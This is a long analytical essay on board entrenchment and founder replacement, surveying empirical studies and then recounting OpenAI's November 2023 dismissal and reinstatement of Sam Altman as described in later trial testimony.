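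### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Independence may matter so little because of how companies define it. Directors normally count as independent if they do not work for the company and have no other significant ties to it, even if the chief executive helped choose them.

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measures co-option as the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. Among S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, 69% of the directors on an average board were independent, but 47% were co-opted. About half of the independent directors had joined after the chief executive they were supposed to supervise.

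Coles and colleagues then tested how closely forced departures of chief executives followed poor share returns. The link was clear on an average board. It was almost two-thirds weaker when the co-opted share of the board was one standard deviation higher (79% instead of 47%), and it nearly disappeared on a fully co-opted board. The overall share of independent directors made no detectable difference, but the link was stronger when more of the board were independent directors who had joined before the chief executive. Independent directors who joined later behaved much like insiders.

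Companies with co-opted boards also paid their chief executives more and had higher capital spending. Shleifer and Vishny would expect this of managers who can invest as they like, although higher spending is not always wasteful.

Co-option could be a result of a chief executive's success, because a good chief executive stays for a long time and new directors eventually replace all the old ones as they retire. Coles and colleagues therefore removed the part of co-option that length of service could explain. The result held, though only weakly in one version. They also used a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that forced some companies to add independent directors. The new directors were formally independent but counted as co-opted because they joined after the chief executive took office. Most of the results held in this test too. This is fairly good evidence that adding independent directors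 under a sitting chief executive does not by itself produce a tougher board.

However, their definition of a forced departure is crude. It covers any chief executive who left before the age of 60, so it includes someone who took a better job at 55 but misses anyone the board fired at 62. The main regressions also exclude every company that had no such departure during the period, which cuts the sample from about 18,000 yearly observations to about 2,000. The excluded companies probably include some whose chief executives were among the least likely in America to be dismissed.

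Another odd finding is that chief executives left before age 60 more often when more of the board was co-opted. This may be an artifact, because co-option builds up during a chief executive's time in office and falls when he leaves. Still, the study found only that co-opted boards respond less to bad results, not that they never dismiss anyone.

The measure works badly for founder-led companies. If a founder has been chief executive from the start, nearly every director joined later and counts as co-opted, even one whom an investor appointed to monitor the founder. Knowing who had the right to choose each director is more useful for these companies.

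### Protection written into the charter

Other researchers measure entrenchment by reading corporate documents. They most often use the E-index, which Bebchuk and two co-authors introduced in 2009. A company gets one point for each of six provisions it has.

- A staggered board, where shareholders elect only a third of the directors each year and so cannot replace a majority at once.
- Limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws.
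- A requirement for more than a simple majority of votes to approve a merger.
- The same kind of requirement for changing the charter.
- A poison pill, which stops a hostile bidder from buying up the shares unless the board agrees.
- A golden parachute, which pays executives a large sum if they lose their jobs after a takeover.

Antounian, Dah and Harakeh (2021), in *Excessive Managerial Entrenchment, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance*, applied the index to S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2016 and found an average score of 3.4. They compared each company's score with the average for its industry in the same year. Where the score was unusually high, poor results were less likely to lead to a change of chief executive, pay was higher, and share returns and company value were lower.

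These findings are correlations, and Antounian and colleagues count any change of chief executive, including ordinary retirements. The poison pill is also a doubtful indicator, because a board can adopt one after a bid arrives, so a company without one may be just as well protected.

A more basic problem is that none of the six provisions limits the board's right to dismiss the chief executive. They protect managers and directors together from shareholders and outside bidders. In the terms of Fisman and colleagues' model, a high score means directors face little penalty for ignoring shareholders, which would help a brave board as much as a timid one. The index would also have been no use for assessing OpenAI in 2023, because its governing nonprofit had no shareholders to keep out.

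### What happens when a founder dies

Even an independent board may keep a founder because it thinks the company cannot manage without him. It is hard to test whether boards are right about this by comparing companies before and after they dismissed their founders, because boards tend to dismiss founders when something is already going wrong, and good successors avoid failing companies. If such a company then collapses, a researcher cannot easily tell whether the dismissal hurt it or came too late.

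Founder deaths are better evidence than dismissals because boards don't choose when they happen. A founder's death is usually unrelated to the company's performance, so companies that lose a founder this way should otherwise resemble those that don't.

In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2015), Becker and Hvide followed 16,127 companies founded in Norway between 1999 and 2007 whose founder owned more than half of the shares. The founders of 205 of these companies died. Becker and Hvide matched each of the 205 with a similar company that started in the same year, and compared how the two fared before and after the death. The founder's death reduced the company's chance of survival by about a quarter and doubled its risk of bankruptcy. Four or five years later, there was no sign of the recovery Becker and Hvide had expected.

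The published version, Becker and Hvide's *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, extended this to nearly 1,500 deaths. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the study used tax records for 73,000 companies and counted anyone with an initial stake of at least 10% as a founder. Among the larger start-ups, sales fell by an average of 60%.

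Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their companies with the deaths of those who had not, to check whether the damage might come from the shock of suddenly losing any leader. The damage was much greater when the chief executive was a founder. Among founders, it was smaller when the person had only provided money and did not work in the business.

These companies were tiny, though, and it is not surprising that a six-person company struggles without its founder. In the earlier version, companies with five to eight employees were already in the second-largest of five size groups. Becker and Hvide found no effect in the largest group, possibly because the companies in it were too varied.

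Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, studied much bigger companies. They found 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012, and concentrated on 152 sudden deaths, such as those in car accidents, because a long illness gives everyone time to adjust. Over four days, the share price fell by an average of 1% relative to what would be expected, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

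But share price reactions varied widely around that average, with falls of at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rises of at least 11% in another tenth. The chief executive's age explains part of this variation. Shares fell by 3.4% on average when the chief executive was under 59 and rose by 4.4% when he was over 65. The gap was wider for founders, with shares falling by 5.9% for young founders and rising by 7.0% for old ones. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control over their companies or are more entrenched, which magnifies the effect of both good and bad founders.

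Investors' reactions seem to have been well informed. Over the next three years, the companies whose shares had reacted worst failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, and those whose shares had reacted best failed 5.7 points less often. But age and the other characteristics that Jenter and colleagues could measure explain only a small part of the variation, so a board could not judge its own founder by age alone.

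The rise in share prices after old founders' deaths is some of the most direct evidence of entrenchment, because shareholders apparently preferred a successor and the board had not appointed one. It does not prove that the board should have dismissed the founder. Deaths provide clean evidence of what a founder contributes, but they do not account for a dismissed founder's power to retaliate.

Staff may leave even when a founder dies. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026) uses US Census records that link workers to their employers, and looks especially at founders who died prematurely. It finds that employee turnover rises significantly when a founder departs. The effect is stronger in older and larger start-ups, and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer, so some employees seem to become more attached over time. A dead founder cannot recruit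 staff to a new company, so poaching cannot explain the departures that follow a death. This suggests that part of the attachment is real and that a board could not remove it by, say, forbidding a dismissed founder to recruit.

Which employees leave also matters. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, used premature deaths to study the effect of losing employees who were not founders. When a start-up lost somebody who had joined in its first year, employment and revenue were lower for at least ten years. Losing a later recruit did only slight and temporary harm. If a founder's departure mainly drives out early staff, the harm could be much greater than one would expect from the number of resignations.

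### What happens when a chief executive falls ill

When a chief executive dies, the company loses one leader and gains another, so the two effects are hard to separate. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) avoided this problem in *Do CEOs Matter?* by studying chief executives who were hospitalized and mostly returned to work. They matched Danish hospital records to 12,753 companies, nearly all of them small or medium-sized, from 1996 to 2012.

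A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay lowered the company's operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level. It also reduced investment and made financial distress more likely. People stay away from work for much longer than they are in the hospital, which helps explain how a ten-day stay could have these effects. Danish employees who spent four to six days in the hospital missed 39 working days in the year, compared with seven for those with no hospital stay.

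Bad results might cause illness through stress, so Bennedsen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only illnesses that doctors do not attribute to stress. They then repeated it using only the deadliest diseases, for which nobody postpones treatment until business is slow. The results were similar both times. The effect was about half as large when other senior managers went to the hospital.

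The effect was larger for younger chief executives, in fast-growing companies and in industries with highly educated staff. AI developers fit that description. But the study measures what a company loses while its chief executive is away without a replacement. The finding is a good reason to have a deputy ready, but it provides very little evidence about how the company would do under a permanent successor.

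### What happens when investors replace a founder

Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies and often take board seats, replace founders fairly often. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) covers 11,929 American start-ups founded between 1995 and 2008, about 15% of which had replaced at least one founder.

Wasserman (2003) suggested that investors replace founders in two different situations, when the business is in trouble and when it is growing so quickly that they doubt the founder can run a much bigger company. A founder can therefore lose the job because the company is succeeding. This is the reverse of Hermalin and Weisbach's account, in which success gives the chief executive a friendlier board.

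In a simple comparison, start-ups that replaced a founder were less likely to end in a stock market listing or a good sale, but Ewens and Marx suspected that many of these companies were already failing. To separate the effect of replacement from the company's condition, they used the law on non-compete agreements, which are contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. The law affected how likely replacement was but did not depend on how the company was doing.

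Fourteen states changed how strictly they enforced these agreements. When a state relaxed its rules, more executives with experience were free to join a start-up, and investors replaced more founders; they replaced fewer when a state tightened its rules. Using only the replacements that these changes explain, Ewens and Marx found that replacing a founder made a listing or an attractive sale more likely, the opposite of what the plain comparison showed. The effect was larger for founders in top executive posts.

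*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* also recognizes the risk that employees loyal to a founder might leave in protest. It does not measure those departures separately, but its estimate of the effect of replacement already includes any damage they caused, and replacement still helped. Almost 40% of replaced founders seemed to stay with the company in another role, though the paper's internet appendix acknowledges that this is hard to establish from outside. With that caveat, replacement appeared to help more when the founder left altogether, the opposite of what one would expect if departing founders usually took the best staff with them.

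The method assumes that weaker non-compete agreements affect a start-up's success only by making it easier to hire a new chief executive, which is open to doubt. They also make it easier to hire engineers and easier to lose them, which could affect the start-up's success whether or not it replaced its founder. The version published in 2018 also discloses a possible conflict of interest: the data came from Correlation Ventures, a firm that Ewens advised and had invested in. Finally, a profitable sale, which investors want, need not be good for the staff or for any public purpose the company had.

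Chen and Thompson (2015), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, found more mixed results among 4,172 Danish start-ups. Companies that replaced their founders were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster. Chen and Thompson argue that replacement is most common among the worst and the best companies, where the founder's ability is least likely to suit the business. J. Daniel Kim, who has also studied founders' departures, is more cautious than Ewens and Marx. In Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves?*, he advises investors not to treat firing a founder as "an automatic lever", because founders often have the authority to push through changes that an outsider could not.

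### How founders can be valuable and still worth replacing

The studies of deaths find that losing a founder is disastrous and the studies of replacement find that it is useful, mostly because they cover different kinds of founders.

Death removes both good and bad founders, whereas investors choose whom to replace. In an invented example, eight founders out of ten are each worth 10 more to their company than any successor, and the other two are each worth 15 less. Removing a founder at random lowers a company's value by 5 on average, while removing only the two weak founders raises it by 15 each time. Jenter and colleagues' results closely resemble this pattern, with large losses at some companies and large gains at others.

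Timing probably matters as well. Investors can wait until they find a good replacement, whereas a company whose founder has just died must take whoever is available. Ewens and Marx's result comes specifically from cases where the supply of executives determined whether a founder was replaced. It therefore means that investors tend to do well when they replace a founder because a capable outsider has become available, not that start-ups in general should replace their founders.

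This evidence supports the view that many founders would be hard to replace, but not the assumption that all of them would be. It also gives directors a reason to look for successors early, because the benefit of replacing a founder seems to depend on having a successor available.

### Applying the results to AI developers

Most chief executives in the big-company studies are not founders. In Lyman's sample, the average chief executive had worked at the company for about nine years before getting the job. The typical company had $2.2 billion in assets, an established business and, presumably, several other managers who knew how to run it. The start-up studies cover founders, but many of the companies had very few employees.

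The evidence is mixed for a very large AI developer that has only just gone public. Jenter and colleagues found that after a chief executive's sudden death, shares fell by 4.0% at companies that had gone public within the previous six years and rose slightly at older ones. This suggests that the developer's chief executive would be hard to replace. But they also found that shares fell by 6.7% at the smallest third of companies and rose by 1.6% at the largest third, which suggests the opposite. Becker and Hvide found larger effects in industries that spend heavily on research, but none among the largest companies they studied.

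Taylor's estimate of almost no entrenchment at the biggest companies may not apply to AI developers, even once they grow that large. He explained that prominent directors fear for their reputations if they keep a bad chief executive. At an AI developer whose researchers might leave, directors may fear for their reputations at least as much if they dismiss a popular one.

Nearly all of these studies also judge success by profits, sales, survival or share prices. A director who guards the company's mission could have good reason to dismiss a founder whose death would lower the share price by 6%. That figure measures what the dismissal might cost investors and leaves out its possible effect on the mission.

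Averages over thousands of ordinary companies are least informative about how a board fares when a founder and staff threaten to leave together. Founders who died could not lead such an exit, and those who were hospitalized were expected back. Founders replaced by venture capitalists could have led one, and some were angry, but probably few had a large company ready to hire their entire staff within days, as Microsoft was ready to hire OpenAI's in November 2023.

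## OpenAI, November 2023: the board's legal powers and the course of the dismissal

Few boards have had more freedom to dismiss a chief executive than OpenAI's had in November 2023, even though outside investors had put billions of dollars into the business it controlled.

Much of what is known about how the board used that power comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI and later started a competing AI company. He accused Altman and others of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. The suit was not about the dismissal, but lawyers for both sides questioned most of the main participants about it under oath.

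### A nonprofit in charge of investors' money

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its directors soon realized that donations would not pay for their plans. In 2019 they moved the staff and operations into a new for-profit company, OpenAI Global, LLC, so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that Microsoft came to hold 49% of OpenAI's for-profit company, and that the nonprofit, the employees and other investors shared the rest through a holding company. But the nonprofit's directors controlled the whole for-profit company. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit.

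OpenAI warned every investor in a notice that they could lose all their money and would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". The company's duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. That mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches people in every subject, and to make it safe and beneficial to all of humanity. As far as Fried and Reiter can tell, the directors' only obligation was to carry out the mission.

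Under the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, only the directors could elect or remove a director. The main outside check on the board came from state attorneys general. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, points out that they could enforce the directors' duty to advance the nonprofit's charitable purpose.

Microsoft had influence over OpenAI's business but no say in who its directors were. Its $10 billion investment in 2023 gave it wider rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with any rival that came closer to building AGI safely and to help that rival instead. Microsoft obtained a veto in 2019 over any merger made for this purpose,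 according to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation.

The for-profit company's operating agreement is private, so Microsoft may have had unreported rights. No known term let Microsoft stop the directors from dismissing the chief executive. The directors told Microsoft about the decision only moments beforehand.

### Six directors and four votes

Six people sat on the board on the morning of November 17, 2023.

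| Director | Other role | Part in the dismissal | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his job and his seat | Chief executive again, and a director again from March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | Lost the chair and his seat, then resigned from the company | President again, but not a director |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted for it | Left the board, and the company in 2024 |
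| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Voted for it | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | Voted for it | Left the board |

A majority of six is four, so the three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, could not outvote the three insiders. They needed Sutskever.

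In a sworn deposition on October 1, 2025 (posted by a user of the forum LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He had made no plans because it did not seem feasible while most of the directors were obviously friendly with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession. Sutskever could not remember exactly who they were, but Shivon Zilis was one of those who left in 2023. She had joined the board in 2020 at Altman's invitation and considered him a friend.

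These departures made a majority against Altman possible but also weakened the board. The majority had no vote to spare, and the board was small and, in Sutskever's opinion, "inexperienced" in board matters.

The four were not close allies either. Sutskever testified that he had rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023. In October of that year, Toner co-authored a paper on AI safety that discussed criticism of OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman complained to her about it because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Sutskever thought that publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and at one point supported the idea, but weeks later he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

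### Information that reached the board late or wrong

McCauley joined the board in 2018. She testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure built to resist investor pressure, but that the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Toner testified that she got used to "the board not being informed about things".

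The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said the directors learned of it from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

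*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes other examples from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, who relied on insiders' accounts. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial additions to the GPT-4 model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Toner partly supported this second account when she said under oath that she had learned of a Microsoft release that skipped the committee.

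The directors were also surprised to discover that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which meant OpenAI's investors would receive none of its profits. Altman said he did not benefit from it.

The last dispute about a safety review came in the same month as the dismissal. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, according to Toner, and Altman told the directors that the model did not need one. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified about what seems to be the same episode. She said Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a model to skip the review. Futurism reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth.

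Zilis had a different concern, about Altman's judgment. OpenAI considered buying large amounts of energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Both disclosed their interests and did not vote, as directors are supposed to do. Zilis still thought the deal was "super out of left field", because Helion had not shown that it could produce power at scale. Her concern does not show that Altman hid anything.

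Some of these episodes look minor on their own, but together they left the directors, in McCauley's words, with "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever considered Altman's dismissal for a year, but he seems to have collected his evidence over a shorter period. He said at the trial that collecting it took months (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). After he discussed his concerns with the independent directors, one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He responded with a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman, and he wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

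Sutskever sent the Altman memo only to the three independent directors, by disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had heard about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, concentrated on how little of the memo Sutskever had checked. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She had also told him a story about Altman's earlier career that she had heard from another executive. Sutskever claimed in the memo that Altman had misrepresented the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior executive, on the review of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had never asked Kwon about it, and he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had suggested colleagues for the directors to question, but did not know of anyone who had questioned them. He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand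 knowledge".

A large part of the written case against the chief executive depended on one senior colleague, and the directors had not checked it before they voted. This does not show that the memo was wrong, and Sutskever said that no new facts had changed his mind about GPT-4 Turbo.

### From the vote to the reversal

According to Hagey, the directors voted on Thursday, November 16. At noon on Friday, Altman joined a video call with all the other directors except Brockman and learned that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Like Klaassen at Allegro, he had received no warning.

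The board announced its decision straight away. It made Murati interim chief executive and, in a statement published by OpenAI, said it expected a "seamless transition" while it looked for a permanent one. Brockman was to give up the chair and keep his job, but he resigned the same day. Fortune (2023) noted that the directors had not consulted OpenAI's largest investors.

By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return, and he and the senior managers negotiated with the board over the weekend. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Murati also wanted Altman back, and testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". When Altman texted her during his absence to ask whether things were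 moving in a good or a bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

According to Hagey, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said they would quit otherwise. Sutskever described a meeting, possibly the same one, at which the executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and he recalled her putting it even more directly.

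Her answer was a defensible reading of the board's duties, though it sounds reckless. The directors were responsible for the mission, and an AI company could conceivably serve humanity best by closing. Sutskever said he could imagine such a case, but that at the time his own answer was "definitely 'No'".

The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend. Sutskever testified that Toner told the others on a call about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. Sutskever did not know what the obstacles were, but Microsoft's reported veto may have been one of them.

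Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and said that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner wrote in a social media post, quoted by Marketing AI Institute, that she had not made the call with Anthropic happen and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support. Both accept that the call took place, and she would know better than he did how it came about, though her denial was not under oath.

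On Sunday, November 19, the board replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, who had run the video streaming site Twitch. The four directors told employees in a memo that the board "firmly stands by its decision". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new research team.

On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Four directors remained on the board, so the other three still had a legal majority without him.

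Those three could have stayed in office, but they agreed to a settlement. Altman would return as chief executive, though not at first as a director. D'Angelo would stay on the board, joined by two new directors: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. OpenAI later dated the decision to November 21, but the announcement is usually dated November 22, probably because late evening in San Francisco is already the next day in New York.

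In messages to staff on November 29, Altman and Taylor confirmed the new board and said Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on it. Altman helped choose the people who would supervise him. In a text thread from that month, which the jury saw, he discussed possible directors with Microsoft's executives. One of the executives, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*.

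### The WilmerHale review

The new board promised an independent review of these events. A committee of Bret Taylor and Summers oversaw it and hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023. Both had become directors under the settlement that brought Altman back, so a finding that he should have stayed dismissed would have been awkward for them. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the two directors' independence.

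WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a short summary of the findings in March 2024. The law firm found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to the dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The summary was more critical of how the directors dismissed Altman. They had hurried, had not warned important stakeholders or made a full inquiry, and had given him no chance to answer. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize OpenAI. Bret Taylor told reporters that the review had also found that the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

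WilmerHale also concluded that the board's November 17 statement, which criticized Altman's candor, accurately described the directors' reasons for dismissing him. This finding concerns what the directors believed. The summary contains no finding on whether Altman had misled them, and it does not mention the GPT-4 approvals, the start-up fund or any other specific episode.

OpenAI published only the summary, and a full report may not exist. OODA Loop wrote at the time that the lawyers had submitted one, but Tech Brew, again drawing on the *New Yorker*, says the investigation never produced a written report. If so, the directors relied on oral briefings, and people disagree about who received them. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Altman says he believes every director who joined after his return was briefed, and an unnamed source calls that "an absolute, outright lie".

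The scope of the review is also disputed. thezvi claims that the lawyers looked only at narrow questions of possible criminality. OpenAI's summary describes a wider review that covered the management and governance issues people had raised with the old board, and others the lawyers identified. Without a report, outsiders cannot tell which description is right.

### Where the sworn accounts agree and differ

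Sutskever gave evidence in person at the trial, as did Altman. The jury watched recorded depositions from Murati, Toner and McCauley.

All of them except Altman questioned his honesty. Murati said he told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", and that he was sometimes deceptive. Toner's reasons for the dismissal included a lack of "honesty and candor" and "resistance to board oversight". McCauley spoke of lies, repeated crises and a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Sutskever said he had acted because he cared about OpenAI and did not want it to be destroyed. He called the dismissal a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

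This agreement is impressive, but the witnesses were not independent of one another. Sutskever got much of his evidence from Murati, and the other directors used his memo. Toner's and Zilis's accounts of the ChatGPT launch are better corroboration, because both described their own experience as directors.

The witnesses also had conflicting interests. Murati and Sutskever had both left OpenAI to found their own AI companies. But Sutskever still had a stake in OpenAI, which he estimated at about $7 billion, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He therefore had reasons to speak well of OpenAI and its leader, so his criticism of Altman deserves some extra weight, while his criticism of the board deserves less because it helped OpenAI's case.

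Musk's lawyers confronted Altman with this testimony during cross-examination, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", blamed "misunderstandings" and described his dismissal as an "incredible betrayal". "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said. His denial contradicts the memo, which accused him of lying, but it is compatible with some of what the directors said, because someone can leave a board badly informed without meaning to deceive it.

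Murati's position is the hardest to summarize because she supplied evidence against Altman, accepted his job, and then wanted him back. In *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Field writes that Murati's documents "mostly confuse her own story". But her criticism of Altman and her support for his return are compatible, because she could think badly of him and still expect his dismissal to do more harm than keeping him.

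The accounts also differ on whether safety was a reason. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. Yet several of the directors' complaints were about safety reviews, and Sutskever told the jury that Altman's conduct was not conducive to developing AI safely. These accounts are largely compatible if the directors objected mainly to what Altman had told them about the reviews. They could have believed GPT-4 Turbo was harmless and still been alarmed that he had misreported whether it needed checking. But for a board whose mission is safe AI, being misinformed about safety reviews is itself a safety problem, and WilmerHale's summary obscures this by sharply separating safety concerns from the board's reasons.

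The board's statement of November 17 referred to a "deliberative review". Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed", and WilmerHale reached the same conclusion. The directors had discussed Altman before they voted, but they had not questioned the people named in the memo or given Altman a chance to reply. Sutskever also said he had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way", which fits WilmerHale's finding that the directors did not anticipate the upheaval.

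### How the trial ended

Musk had asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. If he had won, the court could have ordered the leadership change that the board failed to achieve in 2023.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on nonprofits, testified for Musk that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. He also said that a board should not tolerate incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive, or the release of a model without a safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. His fee was $1,500 an hour, and he based his opinion on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume.

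The jury did not have to decide whether those facts were true, because it found that Musk had sued too late. Its nine members reached that verdict unanimously on May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

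According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, because Musk's claims were out of time, the jurors did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties, or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him, as OpenAI argued. The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors or whether they had been right to dismiss him.

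## Why OpenAI's board gave way: money, staff, investors and the board's own errors

Two of the four directors who dismissed Altman have explained under oath why they let him come back. Sutskever testified that if he had not changed his mind, "the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, 2026). Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's entire staff "changed the calculus for us" (Luciano-Adams, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, 2026).

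The threat of a mass departure swayed the board, but it is less clear how much that threat depended on Altman himself and whether better-prepared directors would have faced it.

### Microsoft's money and computers

OpenAI could not have lasted long without Microsoft, which committed $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). But not all committed money has necessarily been delivered, as Mollman (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* two days after the dismissal. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites a Semafor report from that weekend that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion. It adds that much of Microsoft's investment was probably credits for its cloud computing service. Microsoft could therefore still withhold much of the money, and OpenAI could not use the credits with any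 other supplier.

In return, Microsoft had an exclusive license to build products on OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could still sell its own. Microsoft could also place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI, Piedmont Exedra reports. Under a 2019 OpenAI memo, included in court exhibits that GeekWire examined, "Major Decisions" needed the approval of investors who had supplied most of the capital. Microsoft had supplied 85%, so it alone could block these decisions, which included any merger or dissolution.

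Altman once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI. Microsoft does not appear to have threatened to cut off access during the crisis, and doing so would have hurt Microsoft badly too. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", having given it scarce computing power that Microsoft's own AI teams could have used.

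This funding may not have depended on Altman. He had handled the relationship since 2016, when he negotiated a $50 million donation of computing, and he and Nadella texted each other directly. But Nadella said in his deposition that he and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had decided to invest because they thought OpenAI's research on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Murati had also helped oversee the partnership. A successor who kept the researchers would have kept most of what Microsoft was paying for. The money made losing the researchers extremely dangerous, but it does not by itself explain why the board had to take Altman back.

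### The employees' share sale

The employees had money at stake too. OpenAI had given them few chances to sell their shares, and a tender offer, in which they could sell to investors at a set price, was pending. It closed in February 2024, when the venture capital firm Thrive Capital bought shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year. Ignoring any dilution, shares worth $1 million at the old valuation were worth about $2.8 million at the new one.

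After the dismissal, outside investors began to pull out of planned sales of employees' shares and considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero. Employees could therefore lose fortunes they had expected within weeks. Thrive could lose the value of its existing stake and the chance to buy more.

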